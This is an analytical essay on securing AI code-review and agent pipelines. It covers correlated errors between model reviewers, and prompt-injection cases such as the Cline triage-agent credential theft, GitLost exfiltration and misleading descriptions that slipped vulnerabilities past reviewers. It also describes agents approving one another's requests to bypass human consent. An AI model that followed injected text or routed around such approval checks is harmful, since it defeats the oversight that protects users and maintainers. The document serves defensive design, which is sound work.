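*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects with eight models and three programming languages. The study kept the code the same and varied the wording of the task, the supposed author, or the result of an earlier analysis. Its measure of how far verdicts moved averaged 33.2% for wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The context again changed how readily a model flagged code more than how well it distinguished good code from bad. Some models'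 verdicts moved in the unexpected direction when the prompt included an author's reputation or an earlier result, so a team can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment.

When an earlier result can influence a model's review, pipelines that sort changes by risk first have a particular problem, because a wrong "low-risk" label can make the reviewing model less likely to catch the error. A team can avoid this by withholding the label from the reviewer.

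The main experiments in both papers had no attacker, but both groups also tested deliberately misleading descriptions. Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past two real review systems by revising the descriptions until they worked. Hiding the descriptions from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case. Shahriar and colleagues found that instructing a model to ignore such context did not prevent the problem. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment on 100 samples in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models.

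Hiding the description prevents a reviewer from checking whether the code does what its author intended. A team could run a security review on the code alone and a separate review with the description. The description could then influence only the second review, and approval there need not override an objection from the first.

### When the same case gets different verdicts

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may approve a change on one run and reject it on another. Anthropic's results may show this. A miss rate of 6.6% in 52 actions is 3.4 actions, which a single run can't produce, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs that gave different verdicts. But repeated attacks in GitInject almost always gave the same result, so some verdicts are very stable.

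Variation matters most when someone can try again, as an agent can after a block in auto mode. If an agent made three attempts at the same dangerous thing, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

The real figure is probably lower. If the classifier allows an action because it misreads what the user agreed to, it will tend to make the same mistake each time, and an action it correctly blocks will tend to stay blocked. But Ji et al. and Wu et al. ran each task only once, so their results can't show how often a second attempt would have had a different outcome.

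Different models also give different verdicts on the same material. Pereira and colleagues used three models to judge whether each review comment had identified the known bug. GPT-5-mini scored higher under all three judges when it criticized and revised its own reviews, but the gain ranged from 6.9 to 12.6 percentage points depending on the judge. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 71.7% of 60 comments. The experts did not agree closely with one another either, and agreement scores between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Benchmark figures that depend on a model's judgement, including the one-third detection rate, are therefore more reliable for comparing reviewers under the same judge than for measuring exactly how much they miss.

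A project can measure how consistent its AI reviewer is by submitting each of a set of past changes several times and counting how often the verdict switches. If it switches often, the project shouldn't let a later approval automatically replace an earlier rejection of the same code. Otherwise, an author whose harmful change was rejected might get it approved by requesting another review.

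## When a second check is independent of the first

Two checks make independent errors if one is equally likely to miss a change whether or not the other misses it. If they tend to miss the same changes, their errors are correlated, and the second check adds less than you would expect from its own record.

Organizational independence is a different property. It means that neither reviewer answers to the other or can use the other's credentials, which is roughly what separation of duties requires. This makes it harder for one dishonest reviewer to get a change through, but two honest engineers at different companies can still overlook the same flaw because they learned from the same textbook. A second model guarantees neither kind of independence, since one administrator may control both models and both may have learned the same mistakes.

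### The joint miss rate

Suppose two checks have miss rates *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses across harmful changes, with 0 meaning no correlation. The share of harmful changes that both miss is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two checks are independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation, which subtracts *pq* from the joint miss rate and divides the result by the product of the two standard deviations. For a check that either misses or catches, with miss rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

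With *p* = 10% and *q* = 20%, the square root is 0.12, so 2% of harmful changes get past both checks when *r* = 0 and 8% do when *r* = 0.5. In the correlated case, the second check catches only 20% of the harmful changes that the first check misses, even though it catches 80% of harmful changes overall.

These are the miss rates of the classifier and the reviewers in the hypothetical project. The estimate that Design B's 694 extra reviews prevented 0.8 harmful merges, or about one per 870 reviews, assumes that the reviewers' errors were independent of the classifier's. If *r* is 0.5, the same reviews prevent only 0.2, or about one per 3,500.

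Averages like these describe the harmful changes that a team tested, but an attacker doesn't pick changes at random. Even with *r* = 0, two in every hundred harmful changes pass both checks. An attacker who works out what those changes have in common can submit only changes of that kind, and both checks will miss all of them. An attacker can also add text that steers both models, which creates a correlation that no test on ordinary bugs would reveal.

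### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independent failure dates from 1986 and did not involve AI. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The Airbus A310 already used a two-program variant in its flap controls. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

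In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson required each version to pass 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

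Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. One of the California programs failed on 97 inputs, and one of the Virginia programs, which failed on just 0.23% of inputs overall, failed on 94 of those 97.

Some of these failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs could also cause failures on the same input.

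Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the study had relied on a casual process, classroom programmers and too little testing, and that a later UCLA experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. They added that their students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA study, though they conceded that the earlier study may have used harder inputs. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 other programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They said it reached the same conclusion as theirs and that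 one of their critics had worked on it.

The critics had a stronger point about scale, since the programs averaged only 554 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's programs were small too, and they had limited their conclusion to this one problem.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests.

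| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

A majority vote among three programs failed much less often than a single program in both experiments, but more often than it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. The students' individual failure rates imply about 1 failed vote per million inputs with independent errors, but the actual figure was 40. Among the agents' programs, 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, so the average of 131 failures came entirely from the other 32%.

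Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had denied that ambiguity caused their students' failures. If Ron and colleagues are right about the agents, changing the model or the programming language won't help much when every agent has to guess what the same sentence means.

### Shared errors among language models

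Larger studies of shared errors have used multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies.

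The 60% can't serve as *r* in the formula because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. A check that can only pass or block a change misses a harmful one by passing it, so two such checks that are both wrong about a harmful change always agree. A pipeline's designer needs to know how often both checks are wrong about the same change.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often merely by being right:

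(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of zero means that two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the more capable ones scored higher, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The best models may therefore also be the most alike, which is a problem for a team that wants a second opinion from the best model available. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so neither measured the correlation between current models reviewing code.

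Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

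Models can also favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. In one setting, a model became five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. This bias can arise in a pipeline if an agent writes a change and then reviews it in the same session.

### One model reviewing another's code

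The simplest remedy is to review the code in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued that this improves review. But in Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), fresh-session review scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than a single review in the original session, a difference that chance could explain. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

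Song also tested whether using a different model for the second review helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, containing 150 planted errors. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two Claude reviews together found 42.7%. If the misses of Claude and GPT-5.4 had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which makes *r* about 0.31.

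The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have helped more because it is a better reviewer than because it is a different model. The study may also have undercounted what Claude found. A program matched findings to errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, and nobody checked the program's results by hand.

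In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems and then reviewed the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
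| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |

When reviewing Claude's solutions, the other model fixed no more failures than Claude did and broke many more working solutions. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a review helps most when the reviewer is stronger than the writer, although with only one pair of models they can't separate the effect of a stronger reviewer from that of a different one. The losses also occurred because the reviewer could rewrite the code. A reviewer that can only object would not break working code, though it might hold up a good change.

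### What two checks have in common

Two checks can share several causes of failure at once, and removing one may leave the others in place.

| What the checks share | How both can fail | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The same blind spot appears in both reviews | A model from another family |
| Training data | Different models learn the same mistake from public code | Executed tests or static analysis |
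| Instructions | Both follow a checklist that omits a type of flaw | Separately written instructions, or a person who knows what users need |
| Evidence | Both rely on the author's description or an earlier label | Withheld context, or a record of what the code does when it runs |
| Injected text | One passage steers both verdicts | A check that doesn't follow instructions in text |

Switching to another model family is the easiest change, but it directly addresses only the first cause. In Song's experiment, separate Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors they found on average, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

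Static analysis, in which software looks for known patterns of error without running the code, differs more from a model's review than a second model's review does. It may therefore be the better second check even if it misses far more flaws. If the first check misses 10% of harmful changes and an analyser independently misses 60%, both checks miss 6%. If the second check is instead a model that misses only 20%, but its misses correlate with the first check's (*r* = 0.5), both miss 8%.

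Tests provide evidence that reading the code cannot, but they aren't automatically independent. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Withholding context, as auto mode does with its classifier, helps when the context is misleading but can also hide a flaw. A reviewer who doesn't know that the login page must accept accented letters can't notice that the fix rejects them. A maintainer who remembers the original complaint knows about this requirement even if the pull request doesn't mention it.

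Injected text is the common cause of failure that is hardest to remove by adding models. In GitInject, seven of nine models followed malicious configuration files, including at least one model from each of the three companies. If an attacker had supplied a suitable file for each agent, both models would have followed their files in 16 of the 27 possible pairs from different companies. A file-path rule or a static analyser has no instructions that injected text could override, provided the change being checked can't alter the rule or the analyser's settings.

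### Majority votes

The usual argument for adding reviewers comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. In an example from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority of 14 advisers is right 93.8% of the time when each adviser is right 70% of the time. When the advisers split 8–6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

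Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence assumption with nine models from seven families. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

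where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives a somewhat higher figure for its own panel, in which ten judges were worth 3.51.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison slightly favors the single model, because a team without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, and the best model on the first set was not the best on the second. People also disagree on many of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers.

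The effect of adding reviewers to a pipeline depends just as much on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and block 10% of harmless ones. In the correlated case below, all three give the same verdict half the time and otherwise decide independently, so *r* = 0.5 for each pair.

| Rule | Harmful changes let through, *r* = 0 | Harmful changes let through, *r* = 0.5 | Harmless changes blocked, *r* = 0 | Harmless changes blocked, *r* = 0.5 |
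|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10.4% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Any one can approve | 48.8% | 34.4% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Adding reviewers weakens the gate if any one of them can approve a change. A majority vote can also weaken it when each reviewer misses most flaws. The best AI reviewers in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark missed about two-thirds of the bugs. Three independent reviewers with that miss rate would miss 74% by majority vote, because two of them would rarely notice the same bug. If a single objection could block the change, they would miss only 30%, though the project would have to deal with all three reviewers' false alarms.

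### When an imperfect second check still helps

A change that must pass two checks can't get through more often than it would with either check alone. Correlation reduces the benefit of the second check, but even at *r* = 0.5 the second check lowers the miss rate in the earlier example from 10% to 8%. The voting results from 1986 and 2026 also support the view that a lack of independence alone is not a reason to reject a second check.

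The reply holds only if adding a second check doesn't make the first one worse. Suppose reviewers relax because they know a second check follows, and their miss rate rises from 10% to 15%. With *r* = 0.5, the two checks together now miss 10.1%, slightly more than the first check used to miss alone. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only 3%, which is correct if *r* = 0, so a team that estimates the combined rate this way will underestimate the harm from slightly less careful review.

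The second check must also be able to block a change but not approve it alone, and it shouldn't add credentials that an attacker could steal. Even then, its benefit has to justify its false alarms. A cheap model that catches one in five of the remaining harmful changes may be worth using at a release gate but too disruptive to run on every documentation edit.

A project can estimate *r* by running both checks on changes it knows to be harmful, such as those it had to revert. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, both checks would miss about 4 of 200 such changes if *r* = 0 and 16 if *r* = 0.5. With only 20 changes, the expected numbers are 0.4 and 1.6, which are too close to distinguish. For much rarer failures, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence. A project's list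 of harmful changes also omits any that nobody has discovered, which may be the ones that both checks miss.

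## What enforces separation in practice

Two independent checks protect users only if a change can't reach users without passing both. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, assigned sorting and releasing to different parts of its pipeline, but for about seven weeks a route connected the two.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that the workflow's token could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Production releases had a separate workflow, which Cline later said required a maintainer's approval. Nominally, the sorting agent could not approve or release anything.

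But the agent could run operating system commands, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. It also shared a cache with other workflows, because GitHub gives all workflows on a repository's main branch access to the same one. The cache stores files, such as downloaded libraries, for later jobs to reuse. One of Cline's workflows, which published a test version every night, loaded files from the cache and held the publishing credentials. Someone who steered the sorting agent could therefore plant files in the cache that the nightly job would run.

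This mattered more because the nightly credentials could also publish production versions, as Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection*. The two sites that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens that cover a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline published both versions of the extension under one publisher name. npm, which distributes Cline's command-line program, can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions. The approval rule applied only to the production workflow, not to the credentials, so anyone with the nightly credentials could publish to all users without a maintainer's approval.

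Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company over the next five weeks. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organization, but that page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all its earlier tokens.

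At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes a StepSecurity estimate that people had downloaded the unauthorized version roughly 4,000 times by then. The editor extension, which has millions of installations, was unaffected because Cline had replaced those tokens correctly.

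Neither Cline nor Khan has publicly established how the token was stolen. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached it through the sorting agent, but not whether this attacker did. Khan noticed failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of a tampered cache. He considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. In his tests on a copy of the repository, the agent ran his code every time. The incident shows that a nightly token was enough to publish a production version, and the theft probably began with an issue.

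### How separate roles merge

Shared storage undermines the separation between two jobs when the less trusted job can write files that the more trusted one later uses. To remedy this, Cline stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan had recommended this change, arguing that a release is worth a few extra minutes of building.

GitHub addresses a related problem in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in pipelines. These agents can keep notes between runs, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sorts the runs into four trust levels: merged, approved, unapproved and none. A run can read notes only from its own level and higher ones. An agent working on an unreviewed pull request can therefore use what another agent learned from merged code, but can't leave notes for agents at the merged level. This protects only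 the agents' notes, not the ordinary build cache, so a release job like Cline's would still need to avoid the cache.

A credential merges roles when it lets a job do more than the job is supposed to do. Khan suggested that Cline publish nightly versions as a separate package, under a separate account. Cline instead stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes only through GitHub's workflows. Every version includes a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. An attacker can no longer steal a token and use it a week later. But harmful code inside the release job could still publish a bad version with a genuine record, so Cline also has to keep untrusted files out of that job. Its staff now test whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a list.

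Roles can also merge when one agent has two permissions that are fairly safe separately. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent into using its access to private repositories to obtain private material and its permission to post public comments to leak it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running agents that rules out this combination. No process that can read private data may send it out, so a build step that can read private source code has no network access, and neither do the later steps in the same plan.

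A shared configuration file can let the person who proposes a change also set the rules. In GitInject, a stranger's guidance file reached the model as if the project's owner had written it. L3M prevents agents from editing the shared instructions at the top of their prompts, and only a human can publish those instructions. GitHub Agentic Workflows computes a fingerprint of a workflow's settings when it prepares the workflow, then checks the fingerprint before the workflow runs. This detects later tampering, but GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who controls the source repository can still change the workflow.

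Agents may also be able to approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis which argues that a person can't approve her own request, but agents can in effect approve their own by routing them through each other. For example, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a project can let an agent approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission. The waiting run may be one in which a second agent needs a maintainer's consent before it starts on an outsider's pull request. If the first agent approves that run, the second will read the outsider's text without any person having agreed to it.

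### Requests and writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes an architecture designed on the assumption that agents will try to read and write things they shouldn't. The agent can't change anything on GitHub directly. It requests changes, and other jobs check the requests and carry them out.

| Step | What happens | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the workflow | Reject unsafe settings, such as write permission for the agent | Fixed code |
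| Check the trigger | Confirm that the person who triggered the run has a permitted role | Fixed code |
| Clean the incoming text | Remove untrusted links and hidden control characters, and cut very long text | Fixed code |
| Run the agent | Read the issue and repository, and request changes | Model |
| Store the requests | Save each request as structured data and reject malformed ones | Fixed code |
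| Look for threats | Search the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection | Model by default |
| Apply the requests | Enforce limits on type and number, clean the text, and make the changes | Fixed code |

Suppose the agent has a comment to post on the issue about the login page. It runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine, with a firewall and read-only access to GitHub, so it can't post the comment itself. It writes a request that contains the issue number and the proposed text. After the agent exits, a separate job with permission to write to issues posts the comment, using a credential the agent never has. The job does this only if the owner has allowed comments and the request is within the limit, which is one comment per run by default.

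The agent doesn't hold the key to its own model either. A separate program called a proxy adds it to each request the agent sends to the model. But GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. A steered agent might therefore still run up the project's bill, even if it can't steal the key.

Fixed code enforces limits like these well because no prompt can make it raise them. If an attacker steers an agent into trying to post a thousand comments, the code still allows only one. Cleaning the incoming text is much less effective, because none of the listed steps removes an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. GitHub's diagram therefore overstates the protection when it labels the cleaned text "Safe for AI consumption".

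A second model checks for threats. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that by default this check uses the same AI engine as the agent, with security-focused instructions. The model receives the agent's requests, any code changes and the original context, and returns a verdict. If the check reports a threat or fails to run, the workflow stops before anything changes. This is a sensible default, but the two models may have the same blind spots, and an agent's request could carry an attacker's text from the first model to the second.

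Owners can reduce this overlap by choosing another company's model for the check, or by adding fixed scanners that look for credentials and known code flaws. They can also use the scanners alone or switch the whole check off with one setting. In May 2026, GitHub added a warning mode to its specification. When the check reports a threat in this mode, requests whose results people can review go ahead with a caution and a label. Other requests are stopped or turned into something reviewable. For example, code that the agent wanted to add to an existing pull request becomes a separate pull request. The warning mode helps only if somebody reviews what goes ahead.

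The system most strongly separates requesting an action from carrying it out. This is different from separating judgement from approval, because a job that carries out every permitted request makes no judgement of its own. The difference became more important in April 2026, when GitHub added an experimental option, which owners have to turn on, that lets agents request pull request merges. Owners can make a merge depend on tests, reviews, labels or file paths, so a careful owner could build something like the path-limited fast lane in Design C.

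But suppose the owner lets the agent label changes "low-risk" and merge any change with that label. The agent can then request the label and then the merge. Its classification has become the approval, even though the agent has no write access and the jobs that carry out its requests have narrow permissions. To prevent this, the project has to require something for the merge that the agent can't request, such as a review by a named team.

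### Approval for one exact change

An approval can also apply to a change that the approver never saw. Suppose a maintainer approves the login fix at noon, and at 12:05 an agent adds another edit and merges both. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents make this easier. Before agents, the person who approved a change on GitHub usually merged it through her own account, so the approval and the power to merge went together. Now an agent may hold the credential while she reviews the code somewhere else, so the merge can happen without her approval.

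Their design gives the credential to a separate program, the *commit adapter*, which acts only if it finds a valid approval in a permanent record. The approval includes a *hash*, a short value computed from the change's content, so any edit to the change produces a different hash. Before merging, the adapter checks four conditions.

1. The workflow passed through the approval step that its route required.
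2. The approver decided under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the record, that the system fixed when the process began.
3. The hash of the change matches the one in the approval.
4. If the approval came from an automatic rule or reused an earlier decision, the conditions for doing so were met.

The edit at five past twelve would fail the third condition. The adapter can also use an approval only once in each process, so an agent can't present it again for another merge. A project can reuse an earlier decision on an equivalent change, but the system must write a new approval that traces back to a human decision or an authorized rule. It can't base one reused approval on another, which stops agents from building a chain of approvals that moves further from what a person decided.

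GitHub's rules on who may approve already tie some approvals to the current code, but Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that GitHub doesn't record the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the rules or the route the workflow took. L3M applies a similar idea to build files, which an agent may edit but a human has to approve. The approval is a hash of what that person read, so if the agent changes a single character afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

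None of this would have stopped the unauthorized Cline release unless Cline had also fixed its credentials. Someone with a nightly token that could publish directly could have bypassed an adapter that guarded production releases. Bindschaedler and colleagues require that only the adapter hold the credential for the action it guards. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, which lets an agent go around the adapter.

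The evidence for the design is limited so far. The software that checks whether every route includes the right approval step made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with deliberate faults. Bindschaedler and colleagues also reconstructed approvals from 271,035 past decisions about pull requests, translations and writing suggestions. They didn't test the design in a working pipeline or against an attacker.

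The reconstruction does include a useful test of fast lanes, which let some work skip human review. For pull requests written by agents, the researchers tried reusing earlier decisions on identical changes and letting documentation-only changes skip review if they passed other checks. Together these rules would have avoided 8.5% of reviews, and their outcome differed from the recorded human decision in only about 1% of those cases. For translations, the researchers tried letting short passages on supposedly low-risk subjects skip review if they passed checks on vocabulary and structure, but human reviewers had edited about 63% of the translations this rule would have let through.

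Many of those edits may have been stylistic, so 63% isn't an error rate. But one rule was far better than the other at picking work that people would have accepted unchanged, even though both had the same form and enforcement. A project that introduces a fast lane could run the same comparison on its past reviews before letting any change skip review.

### Counting the parties an outcome requires

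The measure from AuthorityLens (Chen et al., September 2026) can help a team find routes like the one at Cline. It counts the parties an outcome requires by finding the smallest group that can bring it about through at least one route the settings permit.

A release therefore needs a maintainer only if every route to it does. Cline's description of its production workflow was accurate, but an analyst who started from the release would have had to ask which other credentials could publish that package.

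Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between description and reality in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Its Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent could still achieve the same 537 of the 599 listed outcomes without a second party as in the normal Build mode, because it could still run commands and hand work to helpers that could do the same. In Google's Gemini CLI, Plan mode removes the ability to run commands, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

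Gemini's other modes show how approval steps add up. In the default mode, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes need the user's confirmation, so the average number of parties is

(552 + 473) / 552 ≈ 1.86.

Turning on a model reviewer adds another party to 541 of the outcomes and raises the average to

(552 + 473 + 541) / 552 ≈ 2.84.

The set of possible outcomes doesn't change. In Gemini's "Yolo" mode, which prompts for confirmation on only seven outcomes, the same reviewer raises the average from 1.01 to 1.99.

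AuthorityLens also measures how much power each participant has. For each outcome, a participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest group in which it is a necessary member, or zero if there is no such group. The average over the whole list is its *Principal Authority*. When OpenAI's Codex asks a user for approval, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores

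(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.76.

The user scores 0.23. If the assistant starts a helper with the same permissions, the helper also scores 0.76 and the assistant's score stays the same, because neither needs the other. If a reviewer becomes necessary, the assistant's score falls. In Gemini's Yolo mode, adding the model reviewer cut the assistant's score from 0.92 to 0.47. A team that adds an agent as a safeguard can check whether it limits the other agents by seeing whether their scores fall.

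A higher number of parties does not necessarily mean more safety. Gemini's Yolo mode with a model reviewer averages 1.99 parties, compared with 1.47 for Codex when it asks a person, but almost all of Gemini's outcomes in that setup depend on two models and no human. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer as a separate party, however independent or careful it is.

The averages also give every outcome the same weight, although publishing a release matters much more than reading a harmless file. If the analyst overlooks a route, the measure can overstate, but not understate, how many parties an outcome requires.

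A software team probably doesn't need to list 599 outcomes and could start with five: merging a change, publishing a release, editing the approval rules, starting a blocked workflow and obtaining the release credential. For each one, the team would write down the smallest group that could make it happen, then check whether a single text, account or administrator could control the whole group.

### A model that plans and a model that reads

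Most of these controls limit what an agent can do after an attacker has steered it. CaMeL, a 2025 design, instead tries to keep untrusted text from steering the agent's plan. In Jing's summary, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter, which is fixed code, carries out the plan and enforces rules about which actions the system may take. Jing notes that CaMeL claims provable security, and that the Dual LLM pattern is an earlier, less formal version of the idea.

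In issue triage, the planning model might produce three steps without seeing the issue: get the text, ask the quarantined model to choose one of five topics, and apply the matching label. A stranger's text reaches only the second step. It can't add a fourth step that copies a credential into a comment, because the plan already exists and the interpreter follows it. The interpreter is also where a programmer can attach the stranger's more limited authority. Hardy's remedy requires such a place, and an ordinary agent lacks one.

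The stranger can still influence the choice of topic. If the five topics were "low-risk" and four kinds of "high-risk", and a low-risk label skipped review, the stranger could avoid review by getting the agent to choose "low-risk". Separating planning from reading makes the agent safer to run because it can prevent the stranger from steering its actions. But the stranger can still steer its judgement, so its label isn't a safe basis for approval.

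The split also makes some tasks difficult or impossible, because the planner can't adapt to text it hasn't seen. It barely affects labelling an issue, since the steps are the same every time. Fixing a bug is much harder to plan in advance, because the next step usually depends on the error message or the code. If the planner reads that material to decide what to do, an attacker who wrote some of it can steer the plan again. The split therefore suits a classifier or router much better than an agent that writes code.

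Simpler controls have the same trade-off. In Jing's tests, a gate outside the model stopped many more dangerous actions than telling the model to seek approval did, but the gate also refused some harmless tasks.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

A change can satisfy every fixed rule and still be harmful. Suppose the login fix contains a timing flaw like the one Claude missed in GitInject, but edits only permitted files and passes its tests. If a maintainer approves it and the hash matches, the adapter merges exactly the code she read. This introduces a security hole even though every control worked as intended.

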